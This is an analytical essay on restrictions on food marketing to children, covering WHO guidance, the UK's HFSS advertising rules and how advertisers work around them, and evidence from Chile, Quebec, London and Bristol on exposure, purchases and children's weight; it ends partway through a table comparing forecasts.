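The World Health Organization reviewed the wider evidence for its guideline *Policies to protect children from the harmful impact of food marketing* (2023). Among studies that compared voluntary measures with no policy, significantly more found that children's exposure to food marketing, or its persuasive power, had risen than fallen. Studies of mandatory rules did not show this pattern. Counting studies this way ignores the size of each effect, and companies may be more likely to make pledges where marketing is already growing. Voluntary limits did better when they covered a specific technique, such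 as cartoon characters, than when they covered a broad range of techniques that appeal to children.

When the guideline came out, WHO's nutrition director, Francesco Branca, told reporters that calls for responsible marketing "have not had a meaningful impact" (UN Geneva, 2023). Norway reached a similar conclusion. Its regulation builds on the food industry's own scheme but raises the age limit to 18 and gives enforcement to a government agency that actively looks for breaches.

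### What WHO recommends

The 2023 guideline suggests that governments restrict the marketing of unhealthy food that children are exposed to. The rules should be mandatory, protect children of all ages, use a government-led nutrient profile model, and limit the marketing's power to persuade. They should also be broad enough that companies can't move their ads to other media or aim them at older children.

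WHO made this recommendation conditional because it rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. All the studies of actual policies were observational, and their results disagreed, partly because the policies differed so much. Emma Boyland, who also ran the Merseyside trial, led the systematic review behind the recommendation.

Few countries come close to WHO's recommendation. As of May 2022, WHO counted 60 with any policy on food marketing to children, and only 20 of those had mandatory rules. In a survey a few years earlier, 93% of the 28 countries that gave details covered television, and 29% covered social media. Quebec's law protects only under-13s and has no nutrient model. Norway protects everyone under 18, but only from marketing aimed at them, whereas WHO wants rules to cover all the unhealthy food marketing that children see.

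### What an enforcer has to prove

Officials can enforce these laws without proving that an ad manipulated anyone or even made a child want the product. To act against a television ad for ice cream in the UK, the regulator needs the nutrition label, the law's list of product groups, the time of the broadcast and a judgment about whether people would recognize the product. In Chile, a case against a daytime ad depends on what is in the food and when the ad aired.

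Officials in Quebec and Norway have to make harder judgments, but they still judge the ad and its audience rather than the ad's effect. For example, the strawberry milk coloring book would be illegal even if every child at the camp threw it away.

The conditions for Quebec's exemptions are the closest it comes to a rule against manipulation. A cereal box may show elves and princesses because packaging is exempt. But the box is illegal if it tells children to ask their mother to buy the cereal, or suggests that owning the product gives a child a social or psychological advantage over other children. An inspector can check both conditions by reading the box.

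Lawmakers use the evidence that food marketing affects children when they decide whether to have a rule. Once the rule exists, it applies to an ad whether or not the ad is effective. In the UK, a supermarket chain can't show a tub of vanilla ice cream and its price in a TV ad at 8 p.m., however dull the ad is. It can run a cartoon ad for a fromage frais that scores 0 on the government's nutrient profiling model, even if the cartoon leads thousands of children to beg for it.

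## How do advertisers keep advertising under the rules?

A supermarket chain that can't show its vanilla ice cream on television at 8 p.m. can legally show it at 9:05, put it on a billboard, email customers a coupon, or fill the 8 p.m. slot with its logo and a smiling family. This is called displacement: advertising moves from a restricted channel, audience or form to an unrestricted one. Proxy rules encourage displacement because companies can see from a clear rule what they may still do.

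### Buying time in other programs

Britain had the same problem with its first statutory limits, which the broadcasting regulator, Ofcom, announced in 2007. They banned HFSS ads on children's channels and around programs whose audiences had an unusually high share of children aged 4 to 15. As with Chile's 20% threshold, a popular family show could still carry chocolate ads if enough adults were also watching.

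Adams, Tyrrell and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of Restrictions on Television Food Advertising to Children*, compared all the ads broadcast in north-east England in one week of October 2006, before the limits began, with those broadcast in one week of July 2009, after the limits were fully in force. The researchers multiplied each ad's length by the number of people in a viewing panel who watched it, so a 30-second ad with 1,000 viewers counted as 500 person-minutes.

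Companies obeyed the limits almost perfectly. Where the researchers could identify the product, children watched 68,545 person-minutes of advertising that the limits covered, and only 8 of those minutes were for HFSS food, all from a single broadcast. But HFSS ads grew from 5.7% to 8.7% of all the advertising that viewers aged 4 and over watched, and from 6.1% to 7.0% among children. Adams and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.05 for children (99% interval 0.99 to 1.12) and treat it as no change. The two percentages give a ratio of about 1.15, so children's relative exposure may have risen slightly.

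By contrast, Ofcom estimated in its 2008 interim review that children saw 34% less HFSS advertising than in 2005. Part of the gap arises because Ofcom estimated the total amount of HFSS advertising that children saw, while Adams and colleagues measured its share of all the ads they saw. If children saw fewer ads of every kind, the total could fall while the share stayed the same. Ofcom also started from an earlier year, so its figure includes any decline before October 2006. Adams and colleagues also point out that Ofcom used one method to identify HFSS ads before the limits and another afterwards, which could produce an apparent fall by itself.

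Their own study has weaknesses too. It covers two weeks in different seasons, and the researchers had to estimate the nutrients for almost half of the food ads. They collected most of the nutrition data in 2009, so a snack that had become healthier by then might wrongly count as healthy in 2006, which would exaggerate the rise. We can't tell from either figure exactly how far children's exposure fell. But even on Ofcom's estimate, children saw about two-thirds as much HFSS advertising as before. Since companies were obeying the limits, nearly all of it must have come from programs the limits didn't cover.

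The 2026 rules largely close this gap on television by banning product ads before 9 p.m., whoever is watching. Ebiquity's *LHF advertising after the watershed*, an analysis by a media consultancy, describes how companies have responded with "copy swap", running a permitted ad before 9 p.m. and a restricted one afterwards. Soft drink brands, for example, showed their zero-sugar versions during the day and their full-sugar versions at night. Broadcasters proposed the tactic. Companies that used it could still buy airtime at their usual prices, while those that advertised only after 9 p.m. faced a premium of 30 to 50%.

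### Showing the brand without the product

A company can also keep its daytime slot by leaving the product out of the ad. Regulations that the UK government made in 2025 exempt ads that promote a brand, or the brand of a range of products, from the ban. An ad loses the exemption if it depicts a specific less healthy product, whether by name, picture, logo or sound, or if it includes a realistic picture of food that looks the same as a less healthy product. A "specific" product is one that differs from others in more than its pack size or packaging.

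The ASA's first rulings under the new rules, published in 2026, show how fine these distinctions are. Bite Back had complained about an Instagram ad for M&M's with two cartoon sweets, a round green one and an oval yellow one. Mars, which makes M&M's, argued that the characters were mascots for the whole brand and also appeared on clothing and gifts. The ASA accepted this for the green character, because several varieties of M&M's are round. But only Peanut M&M's are oval, and they come in packs of the same yellow, so the ASA ruled that the yellow character depicted a specific product and the ad broke the rules.

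Every variety of M&M's is high in fat, salt or sugar (HFSS), but an ad showing only the green character would probably still be legal. A company that advertises with a mascot is better off selling several unhealthy products that look alike than one that stands out.

KFC's ads showed two burgers and two colas for £5.99 and drew 28 complaints. The pictured burgers and drinks all passed the nutrient model, but the ads didn't name them, so the ASA compared the picture with the rest of KFC's menu. The only other burger that looked the same also passed, and the ASA cleared the ads.

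Domino's advertised "Price Slice on all pizza from just £10" beside a photograph of its Vegi Supreme, a vegetable pizza that passes the nutrient profiling model. The ASA agreed that people would take the ads to be for the whole range, including less healthy pizzas, but cleared them because the pictured pizza didn't look like any of the less healthy ones. A medium Vegi Supreme with a stuffed crust fails the model, but the filling would have been visible where the pictured pizza was sliced.

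Domino's lost a separate case over its Cheeky Little Pizza range. *Less healthy, more scrutiny* (2026), a review of the rulings by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that an outside supplier had wrongly classified the sausage and bacon version as passing. Domino's and the broadcaster had relied on the data in good faith, but this was no defense. Companies can use the exemption safely if they check the nutrient score of everything that resembles the food in the picture. Ebiquity also describes a chocolate company that removed the chocolate from its daytime ad and relied on viewers to recognize the brand.

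*Mind the gaps*, a 2026 report by Nesta, a British research foundation that works to halve obesity, found that 36% of UK food and drink advertising spending, or £824 million, already went on exempt brand ads before anyone had to change an ad. Supermarkets and other retailers spent 63% of their food advertising money on brand ads, and manufacturers only about 10%, so manufacturers have the most room to switch. The eating experiments leave the effect of brand ads uncertain, so it is hard to say how much of an ad's effect remains after the switch.

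### Billboards, apps and unpaid posts

The 2026 ban covers television and paid online media, so a company can move the same product picture to a bus stop. Outdoor ads face only the older 25% audience rule and a ban on advertising HFSS products within 100 meters of schools. The government exempted outdoor advertising because children spend most of their media time with television and the internet, and because it judged that banning outdoor ads would not cut childhood obesity enough to be justified.

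Food companies' spending on outdoor advertising rose by 59% after inflation between 2018, when the government first proposed the new restrictions, and 2024, according to Nesta. The Media Leader's *OOH adspend continues to exceed pre-pandemic levels in the UK* reports that food's share of all outdoor advertising rose from 9.5% in 2021 to 14.6% in 2025. This is weak evidence that the restrictions pushed advertising outdoors, because the figures include healthy food and most of the growth came before the ban. Companies also had a financial reason to move. Television had become more expensive, and showing an ad to a thousand viewers there costs about £20 to £25, compared with £2 to £20 on a billboard.

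Companies have still more freedom in owned media, such as their own emails and app notifications. In 2020 the government consulted on whether the rules should cover unpaid posts and direct emails, but it dropped them in 2021 after the industry objected. Nesta asked a representative sample of more than 1,500 adults to spend a day recording the food and drink marketing they received by email, text and app notification. Nearly three-quarters received at least one message, and 22% received three or more. Of the messages, 64% promoted an unhealthy product or a brand associated with unhealthy food, and about 40% used an urgent phrase such as "today only". In the most deprived areas, 65% of messages came from brands associated with unhealthy food, compared with 45% in the least deprived.

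The participants classified the brands themselves, and the study left out children, so it doesn't measure what a 14-year-old with a burger chain's app receives. It is still one of the few independent counts of these messages. Companies often tailor them to the recipient, and nobody else sees them. A burger chain could have an AI system write each customer a lunchtime notification based on past orders, and the ban would not apply because the chain would not be paying anyone for the space. The ban probably would apply if the chain paid a chatbot company to recommend its burgers.

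Unpaid social media posts are also exempt. *What are HFSS Advertising Rules?*, by the campaign group Bite Back, reports that 72% of the food posts on Instagram and TikTok by the ten biggest food chains were for HFSS products. Hospitality and advertising bodies rejected the group's accusation that the chains were dodging the law, according to the trade magazine The Grocer. The government had decided to allow these posts, but a teenager who sees a picture of a burger may not notice whether the chain paid to put it there.

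### Products outside the definition

Companies don't need a loophole to advertise some unhealthy products, such as chocolate spread and toffee-coated nuts, because the 13 groups leave them out. Nesta estimates that HFSS products account for 41% of spending in large supermarkets, and that the 13 groups cover only about 40% of that HFSS spending. The list is partly meant to avoid banning ads for olive oil, Brazil nuts and whole milk, which also fail the nutrient model.

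Other products pass because the model dates from 2004–05. Obesity Health Alliance's *The 2018 Nutrient Profiling Model* (2026) looked at the ads shown before 9 p.m. during the final of *Britain's Got Talent*, a popular family program. Six of the seven identifiable products from the restricted groups, including burgers and crisps, passed the current model but would, by the Alliance's estimate, fail the updated one. In a Tesco superstore, the same was true of 45 of the 68 products from restricted groups on display at the ends of aisles. The Alliance campaigns for stricter rules and checked only one program and one store, but the examples show that the choice of model affects which products are restricted. The government finished consulting on the updated model in June 2026 and had not responded by October.

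The government wants companies to change their recipes to pass, so this is not a loophole. But the rules don't reward partial improvements to products far above the pass mark. If a company cuts a biscuit's sugar enough to lower its score from 20 to 10, the biscuit is as restricted as before. The company can spend the money it would have spent on the new recipe on brand ads instead.

Small companies are exempt whatever they sell. The bubble tea chain Bubbleology avoided a ruling by showing that it and its franchisees employed 227 people, below the limit of 250. A branch of the fried chicken chain Morley's could not use the exemption because the ASA counts staff across the whole franchise network.

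### How much advertising do the rules reach?

Nesta has tried to estimate the combined size of these gaps using data from Nielsen, a company that tracks advertising. It started with a detailed dataset that puts UK spending on food and drink advertising in 2024 at about £2.3 billion, slightly below the £2.41 billion in Nielsen's long-run series. Nesta then removed, step by step, all the spending that the rules don't cover.

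| What remains after each step | Spending | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| All food and drink advertising | £2.3 billion | 100% |
| Only television, online and social media | £1.4 billion | 62% |
| Leaving out television after 9 p.m. | £1.1 billion | 49% |
| Leaving out brand advertising | £730 million | 32% |
| Only the 13 product groups | £360 million | 15% |
| Only HFSS products | £190 million | 8% |

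It then estimated how companies would respond. It assumed that half of the £190 million would move to brand ads, and that 79% of the rest would move to unrestricted media such as billboards:

£190 million × 0.50 = £95 million

£95 million × 0.21 ≈ £20 million

The rules would therefore remove about £20 million of advertising a year, which is 1% of the total and roughly what Domino's alone spends.

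The 50% is a guess, which Nesta calls tentative because there is so little evidence. The final figure depends heavily on the 79%, which comes from a 2021 government assessment. If no company switched to brand ads, the figure would still be only about £40 million, or under 2%. If half switched but only 40% of the remaining money moved to other media, it would be about £57 million, or 2.5%. Nesta also notes that companies may have moved some money before the ban began, in which case less would move now and the rules would affect more than 1%.

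The £190 million estimate also rests on assumptions. Nielsen's data don't show which ads were for HFSS products, so Nesta assumed that companies divide their advertising the way shoppers divide their spending. Nesta also couldn't identify ads for product ranges, such as McDonald's Happy Meals, which are exempt too, so the true coverage may be below 8%.

The total understates the rules' reach because it includes ads for vegetables, alcohol and supermarkets in general. Nesta estimates that companies spend £670 million advertising the products the rules target, which are HFSS foods in the 13 groups. The rules cover 28% of that spending before companies respond and about 3% afterwards. The effect is still small, but this is a fairer measure of it, given what the law was meant to do.

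Nesta estimates that closing the gaps would raise the share of all food and drink advertising covered by the rules from 8% to up to 33%. Covering unhealthy brands would raise it to 16%, adding outdoor ads would raise it to 24%, and including every HFSS product would raise it to 33%, or 30% without alcohol. These figures do not allow for companies moving their spending elsewhere, so the fair comparison is with 8%. Companies could still move money to radio, print or their own apps, but they would have fewer options.

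All of these figures measure spending, not exposure. A company that moves £1,000 from television, which costs £22 per thousand views, to billboards, which cost £10, gets 100,000 views instead of about 45,000. People may pay less attention to a billboard than to a commercial, and fewer of those views may be by children. But the company could spend less on advertising and still be seen more often.

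### What the first year's data show

The rules have clearly changed television advertising. Large companies began following them voluntarily in October 2025, three months before they became law. Ebiquity found that the amount of television advertising in the last three months of 2025 was 61% lower than a year earlier for confectionery and snacks and 72% lower for frozen food, while television advertising as a whole fell by 7%. Five of the twelve confectionery and snack brands that had advertised most heavily stopped advertising on traditional television.

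Meier (2026) reported in *Week in Review* that the rules cost the broadcaster ITV about £20 million in revenue in the first half of 2026, though its total revenue still rose by 2%, partly because of the football World Cup. ITV's six-month loss matches Nesta's estimate for the whole industry in a year, but Nesta counts only money that leaves unhealthy food advertising altogether, whereas ITV also loses money when a chocolate company moves its budget to billboards.

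Business Quarter's *Advertising restrictions reshape British Christmas campaigns* (2026) cites an analysis by the advertising technology company XR, which found far fewer identifiable "less healthy" products in British Christmas ads and more celebrities. This is consistent with a ban that covers products but exempts brands. None of these figures shows where the missing money went. Ebiquity, a firm that sells advice to advertisers, forecasts that broadcasters' streaming services will gain most, since companies can advertise restricted products there after 9 p.m.

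### Cutting the price

A company that can't advertise can still cut its prices. The government's calorie estimates assumed that companies would not do this. In *The Effects of Banning Advertising in Junk Food Markets* (2018), the economists Dubois, Griffith and O'Connell concluded that companies in the UK crisps market would. They used data on which ads households had been exposed to and which crisps they bought to estimate how advertising affects demand. They then simulated a ban and let the companies in the model choose new prices.

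Advertising does more than attract customers. It can also make them less sensitive to price, because someone who wants a particular brand will pay extra for it. Without advertising, rival bags of crisps seem more alike, and companies have to compete harder on price. A textbook formula shows how this works. A company that wants the largest profit sets its price at

cost × e ÷ (e − 1)

where e is the percentage by which its sales fall when it raises the price by 1%. Suppose a bag costs 40p to make and sell. If e is 3, the best price is 60p. If a ban makes customers more sensitive to price and e rises to 4, the best price falls to about 53p. (These numbers are invented, and the economists' model is much more detailed.) Some people who would have stopped buying crisps without the ads buy them because they are cheaper.

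In the simulation, the ban reduced crisp sales, but lower prices and people switching to other junk food cancelled part of its health benefit. The model covers only a complete ban on crisp advertising, while the 2026 rules still allow brand ads. Crisp makers may therefore feel less pressure to cut prices than in the model, but the rules will also remove less advertising. A tax on the product would avoid the problem of lower prices, because it raises the price directly.

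### Eight years of consultation

Companies could also keep advertising by getting the start date moved. The government proposed the 9 p.m. limit in 2018. In 2021 it planned to start by the end of 2022, but it then moved the date to January 2024, October 2025, and finally January 2026, when the rules began. Nesta counts eight consultations before then, five run by the government and three by the ASA.

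The industry argued for more time mainly on practical grounds. It asked for at least a year to prepare after the advertising regulator published its guidance, which was slow to arrive. A company that plans its campaigns a year ahead does need to know which products the rules cover.

The last delay also changed the rules. In early 2025 the ASA published draft guidance suggesting that the ban might cover some ads that showed no product, if people associated the brand closely enough with less healthy food. Companies objected, and the government exempted brand advertising by law. This gave the industry a clear answer, but only by removing the cases that were hard to decide.

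Nesta also reports that between 2010 and 2023 ministers met food businesses and their trade associations about 40 times as often as they met food charities and public interest groups. That alone doesn't prove that lobbying worked, because food businesses are far more numerous and discuss trade, jobs and safety with ministers as well as advertising. The decisions on owned media and brand ads are better evidence, because in both cases the government narrowed the rules after the industry objected.

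### The case for the exemptions

The best argument for the brand exemption is that many companies sell both healthier and less healthy products. A ban on all McDonald's ads would stop the company from advertising salads and give it less reason to improve its recipes. The early rulings partly support this argument. The KFC and Domino's ads that passed showed food that meets the nutrient standard, and the daytime soft drink ads showed zero-sugar versions. The argument is much weaker for M&M's, since the brand has no healthier variety to promote.

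Critics of the exemption also need a workable alternative. Nesta admits it could not find a precise way to define an unhealthy brand from the data it had. It suggests allowing brand ads only if they feature a healthier product, as Abu Dhabi does, or only if most products in the range are not HFSS. Under Abu Dhabi's approach, Domino's could advertise its brand with a vegetable pizza, but Mars could not advertise M&M's with a cartoon.

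The wider industry objects to the restrictions themselves. The Advertising Association's *AA comment in response to Health Select Committee report* claims that decades of research show advertising does not contribute to long-term changes in obesity. The committee had recommended in July 2026 that the ban be extended to brand ads and that outdoor advertising of HFSS food end by July 2027 (Mishra, 2026). If the Association is right, both the existing ban and closing its gaps would be pointless. But companies seem to think that advertising sells food, since they have moved so much of their advertising to places where it is still legal.

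## Did the restrictions change what children see, what families buy and how much children weigh?

Moving ads elsewhere weakens a restriction but doesn't necessarily cancel it. For a ban on junk food marketing to lower children's weight, children must see less of the marketing, families must buy less unhealthy food, and children must eat less overall. Chile has the fullest evidence, with studies of each step. But its law also required warning labels and banned the sale of unhealthy food in schools, so it's often unclear from the studies which part of the law had an effect.

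### What children saw

For *Food Advertising on Television* (2020), researchers recorded two weeks of programming on the eight channels most popular with young Chileans before the law began in June 2016, and another two weeks a year later. The share of food ads that promoted unhealthy products fell from 41.9% to 14.8%. The share fell from 49.7% to 12.7% in children's programs, and from 38.5% to 15.7% in programs for general audiences, where the law still allowed these ads if their content wasn't aimed at children. Most of the remaining ads for unhealthy products that used cartoons, toys or similar appeals were on foreign-owned cable channels.

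Dillman Carpentier and colleagues followed the same kinds of channels until 2019 and reported a much higher starting point. By their count, unhealthy products made up 70% of food ads in 2016, 45% in 2017 and 29% in 2019, after the daytime ban. The two studies differ mainly in their definition of unhealthy. The earlier one used the law's first limits, which allowed up to 22.5 grams of sugar per 100 grams of solid food. Dillman Carpentier and colleagues applied the final limit of 10 grams to every year, so a cereal with 15 grams counts as unhealthy only in their study. Using one limit makes the years easier to compare. But the final limits were not yet in force in spring 2019, so some of the 540 unhealthy ads a week that they found between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. were probably legal. Others broke the ban, according to the Global Food Research Program's *Children in Chile saw 73% fewer TV ads for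 unhealthy foods*, a summary by the research team.

The team calculated the falls in exposure, 57% after the first phase and 73% after the daytime ban, from the number of ads and the audience ratings for children aged 4 to 12. Between 10 p.m. and midnight, when most of these ads were still legal, their number fell by 56% from 2016 to 2019, so companies did not respond by advertising more in the late evening. In Britain, by contrast, companies responded to the 2007 limits by advertising in family programs.

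As Dillman Carpentier and colleagues note, children's programs were losing viewers over the same years, so the law probably did not cause the whole 73% fall. They had no comparison country and counted only television ads while companies were spending more online.

### What families bought

Taillie, Bercholz and colleagues (2024), in *Decreases in purchases of energy, sodium, sugar, and saturated fat*, tracked the grocery shopping of 2,844 urban Chilean households from July 2013 to June 2019. The law applied to the whole country at once, leaving no unaffected region for comparison, so the researchers projected the trend from the three years before the law and measured how far purchases fell below it.

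In the year after Chile's daytime ban and stricter nutrient limits began, households bought 23% fewer calories from restricted products than the trend predicted, a drop of about 52 calories per person per day. They bought 15 more calories of other products, so total calories purchased fell by 36 a day, or 8.3% (95% interval 5.0% to 11.6%). About two-thirds of this reduction came from drinks. Families had a lot of room to cut back on sugary drinks because Chile had the world's highest sales of them per person between 2009 and 2014, according to *Immediate Beverage Reformulation and Sustained Consumer Behavior Change*.

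Some of the fall in purchases of restricted products came from manufacturers changing their recipes. A family that kept buying the same yogurt after its maker cut the sugar enough to avoid the restrictions would count as buying fewer restricted products.

It is unclear whether the second phase reduced calories further. Purchases of restricted products kept falling, but purchases of other products rose. Total calories purchased were 40 a day below the trend in the first phase and 36 below it in the second. Sugar purchases fell further, from 17.6% to 20.2% below the trend. Chile tightened its nutrient limits at the same time as it banned daytime ads, so the researchers could not separate the effects of the two changes.

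The estimates also depend on how the researchers project the trend, and some results changed when they used a shorter period before the law. *The Impact of Mandatory Food-Marketing Regulations on Purchase and Exposure*, a review, cites an earlier evaluation which estimated that total calories fell 4% in the first phase. Taillie and colleagues estimated a fall of 8.8%.

The effect of advertising is easier to isolate in Quebec because its ban didn't come with warning labels. Kathy Baylis, an economist at the University of Illinois, and Tirtha Dhar of the University of British Columbia studied household spending on fast food from 1984 to 1992. They compared French-speaking households with English-speaking ones, which the ban was less likely to affect, presumably because they used more media from outside the province. They estimated that the ban made households 13% less likely to buy fast food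 and cut spending on it by US$88 million a year. Families that still bought fast food did not spend less on it. The data begin four years after the ban did, so Baylis and Dhar could not check what these families bought before it and had to assume that their comparisons accounted for all other differences in taste between the groups.

### Why did London's ban seem to work when Bristol's didn't?

In February 2019 London banned ads for HFSS products from its public transport network, including trains, stations, many buses and bus stops. Researchers compared the food shopping of 977 London households with that of 993 households in the north of England. Members of each household scanned the food they brought home, from 36 weeks before the ban until 44 weeks after it.

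The researchers estimated that London households bought 1,001 fewer calories a week from HFSS products than they would have without the ban. That is a reduction of 6.7% (95% interval 3.2% to 10.1%), or about 55 calories per person per day. The largest reduction, 19.4%, was in calories from chocolate and sweets. Calories from sugary drinks, sugary cereals and savory snacks did not fall significantly. This pattern fits the rule, because chocolate makers had to stop advertising on the network, while a soft drink company could advertise its zero-sugar version.

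The researchers described the result as slower growth, because the underlying trend in HFSS purchases was rising in both areas. How much the ban slowed that growth depends heavily on their model. Average HFSS purchases in London were 14,200 calories a week before the ban and 13,991 after it. In the north they were 15,777 and 15,697. The subtraction used for the two imaginary cities earlier gives

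(13,991 − 14,200) − (15,697 − 15,777) = −129 calories a week

or about 1%. The rest of the 1,001 comes from the model, which adjusts for differences between households and for festivals, and projects forward London's trend from before the ban. The adjustments may be right. But 36 weeks is less than a year, so the researchers could not compare that trend with the same months of an earlier year. The true effect is probably less certain than the interval suggests.

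Some checks support the researchers' estimate. When they pretended that the ban had started in September 2018, they found no effect. Purchases of healthier food did not change. The fall looked larger among people who used public transport, although that difference could be due to chance.

Bristol's council announced a similar ban in November 2021 for the advertising sites it owns, mostly at bus stops. The ban, which also covered alcohol, gambling and payday loans, took effect around April 2022 as old contracts ended. Buckland, Sillero-Rejon and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the changes in household purchases of foods and drinks*, compared 217 Bristol households with 795 in Cardiff, Sheffield and the area around Gloucestershire. Bristol households bought an estimated 6.1% more calories from HFSS products than they would have without the ban, with an interval from 0.7% less to 12.9% more.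 The researchers concluded there was no evidence of a change.

The study was small and designed to detect a change of 8.7% or more, so it could easily have missed an effect the size of London's. But its size doesn't explain why it estimated an increase in purchases, or why the interval extended only to a fall of 0.7%. Buckland and colleagues suggest that differences they couldn't measure may have pushed the estimate up. If such differences can shift Bristol's result by several percentage points, they might also have shifted London's.

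Buckland and colleagues mainly blame the ban's limited coverage. The council owns about 30% of Bristol's outdoor advertising, but London's transport network accounted for only 40% of outdoor advertising spending there. If the effect were proportional to coverage, Bristol's ban should have had three-quarters of London's effect, a fall of about 5%. The interval rules that out. The comparison is rough because one figure measures advertising sites and the other spending, but the two percentages alone can't explain the difference between the cities' results.

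The number of unhealthy ads that people stopped seeing matters more, and London and Bristol probably differed more on that. London's network had 132,060 advertising spaces in trains and stations, and more than 5,000 at bus shelters. Bristol's ban affected 861 spaces at 283 bus stops. Toumpakari, Buckland and colleagues (2026), in *Change in Advertising Exposure of Unhealthy Commodities*, photographed the ads at Bristol's council-owned shelters. Only 11.3% promoted HFSS products or the other banned categories in the first survey, or about 97 ads. The share fell to 3.6% a year later and 0.8% six months after that. The first survey ran from February to July 2022, when the ban was already taking effect, so the original share may have been higher.

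Over the same period, the share of unhealthy ads at council shelters in neighboring South Gloucestershire rose from 0.9% to 18.1%. Advertisers could have moved these ads from Bristol, but the researchers found few unhealthy ads near the boundary. The numbers are also small, since 18.1% is only 29 ads.

Coverage is therefore a good explanation for Bristol's result, but it doesn't confirm London's. Toumpakari and colleagues point out that the London evaluation did not measure advertising before and after the ban. Without that count, we can't tell whether the ban removed enough ads to explain a 6.7% fall in purchases.

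### Did fewer ads lead children to eat less?

In *Examining Chile's unique food marketing policy*, Jensen Madrigal, Dillman Carpentier and colleagues tried to isolate the role of television ads by studying individual children. They used records of what 940 children ate in a day in 2016 and 853 in 2017, all aged 4 to 6, and used each child's television habits to estimate how many unhealthy food ads the child saw. Children's estimated exposure to these ads and their consumption of unhealthy food both fell after the law began, but the change in ads did not explain the change in consumption.

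The method, called mediation analysis, splits a policy's effect into the part that works through one cause and the part that works in other ways. Suppose a law cuts the ads a child sees by 4 minutes a week, and each weekly minute of ads goes with 5 extra calories of unhealthy food a day. The law's effect through ads is then

4 × 5 = 20 calories a day

If children ate 100 fewer calories of unhealthy food altogether, ads would explain 20% of the fall.

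*TV advertising and dietary intake in adolescents* (Jensen, Dillman Carpentier and colleagues, 2021) used the same approach with 721 adolescents aged 12 to 14 from low- and middle-income areas of Santiago. Ad exposure fell in this group too, and the researchers again found no evidence that the drop explained changes in diet. Unhealthy food intake fell only among the adolescents who had seen relatively few unhealthy ads before the law. If losing the ads had caused the change, we would expect a larger fall among those who had seen the most.

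These results may mean that warning labels and the school sales ban did most of the work. They may also mean that the effect of the ads was too small to detect. Before the law, the adolescents saw an average of 7.5 minutes of unhealthy food ads a week. Exposure fell by 58%, which is about 37 seconds a day. Using the 14 calories a minute from the eating experiments, the expected reduction is

0.62 × 14 ≈ 9 calories a day

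The adolescents ate an average of 555 calories of unhealthy food a day, but the amount varied widely among them and most described only one day's meals each year, so a study of this size could not reliably detect a change of 9 calories. If the 9-calorie estimate is about right, though, television ads would explain only about a fifth of the 40-calorie fall in daily purchases that Taillie and colleagues estimated for the law's first phase.

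Children consumed less sugar, saturated fat and sodium at school, but the Global Food Research Program reports some evidence that they consumed more outside school, which may have offset part of the reduction.

### How much children weigh

The first national study of the law's effect on weight, *The impact of Chile's multipronged food labelling and advertising law* (Paraje, Valdés and colleagues, 2026), appeared in June 2026. It analyzed the records of 321,597 children in public and publicly subsidized schools, where staff weigh and measure children in prekindergarten, kindergarten and first grade. The law took effect everywhere on the same day, so the study compared children who started school in different years.

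| Prekindergarten (age 4) | Kindergarten (age 5) | First grade (age 6) | Time under the law by the end of first grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | None |
| 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | None |
| 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | About 6 months |
| 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | Up to 18 months |

The share of Chilean children who are overweight or obese usually rises during these years. The researchers tested whether it rose less for children who started school in 2014 and 2015 than for those who started earlier. The method is the same as in the purchase studies, except that it measures the change between school grades instead of the change from before the law to after it.

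After 18 months under the law, the estimated probability of being overweight or obese was 2.85% lower for girls (95% interval 1.63 to 4.07) and 2.40% lower for boys (1.22 to 3.58). After 6 months, it was 1.91% lower for girls and 2.24% lower for boys. The extra year made almost no difference for boys, although the researchers expected longer exposure to have a larger effect.

It is unclear whether these figures are percentage points or changes relative to the starting rate. If they are percentage points, the law prevented about 28 cases of excess weight among every 1,000 girls. But the notes to the results describe them as relative changes. About 48% of girls had excess weight in prekindergarten, so a relative reduction of 2.85% would be about 1.4 percentage points, or 14 girls in every 1,000. For boys, the same calculation gives about 1.2 points.

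The smaller figures fit the study's other measure better. The children's average body mass index (weight relative to height), adjusted for age, fell by about 0.03 standard deviations. About half the children were above the cutoff for excess weight, so if every child's index had fallen by that much, roughly one child in a hundred would have moved below it. The larger figures could still be right if the law mostly affected children close to the cutoff.

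The comparison assumes that, without the law, the later groups would have gained weight in the same way as the earlier ones. Researchers could partly check this for the children who started in 2014, because schools had measured them twice before the law. The boys had followed the same trend as earlier boys, but the girls seemed to have been gaining excess weight slightly faster than earlier girls. The law did more for girls than the study estimates if that faster gain would have continued without it, and less if the gain would have faded anyway. Paraje and colleagues advise caution about the results for girls.

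They could not run this test for the children who started in 2015, because schools had measured them only once before the law. The 18-month estimates are therefore the least tested.

The researchers left out 39% of the original sample of 525,821 children, mainly because those children had repeated or skipped a grade or because family data were missing. The estimated effects were generally larger in analyses with broader samples, but smaller in one that controlled for each child's fixed characteristics.

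Even if the law reduced excess weight, the study can't show that the marketing restrictions were responsible. Companies were also changing recipes, and within six months the share of packaged products above the law's limits fell from 55% to 44%. The researchers found no significant effect among children whose mothers had not finished high school, and suggest that more educated mothers may make better use of nutrition labels. That would point to the labels as a cause, though more educated mothers also tend to have more money for healthier food. However, Taillie and colleagues found similar falls in total calories bought by richer and poorer households.

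The weight data end in 2017, so the study can't show what the daytime advertising ban achieved. Nationally, the childhood obesity rate fell from 24.6% in 2016 to 23.3% in 2023, according to *Changes in Children's Adherence to Sustainable Healthy Diets*. Many other things changed in those years, including during the pandemic, so this small fall is weak evidence either way.

### How the forecasts compare

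Governments often have to decide on a rule before anyone can measure its effects, so they rely on models. The UK government forecast that children would consume 7.2 billion fewer calories a year. That is about 1.4 a day for each of the 13.7 million UK children counted by Mytton, Boyland and colleagues (2020) in *The potential health impact of restricting less-healthy food and beverage advertising*. Their own forecast was about six times as large. They modelled a ban on all HFSS television ads before 9 p.m. and estimated that the average child would see 1.5 fewer ads a day, each lasting about 26 seconds. At 14.2 calories per minute of advertising, this would cut intake by about 9 calories a day. Using equations that link calorie intake to body weight, they estimated that 40,000 fewer UK children would have obesity (range 12,000 to 81,000), a fall of 4.6%. If companies moved all the ads to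 after 9 p.m., the benefit would shrink by about two-thirds.

Their forecast used viewing data from 2015, when children saw more television advertising. In the model, a ban cut children's exposure to HFSS ads by about 39 seconds a day, but the government later estimated that children were seeing only 15 seconds of these ads a day on television in total. The model also assumed that the ban would cover advertising for all HFSS products. The actual rules are much narrower, and Nesta expects them to remove only about 1% of food and drink advertising.

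| Estimate | What it covers | Calories per person per day |
|---|---|---|
| UK government forecast | Children, under the television and online rules | 1.4 |
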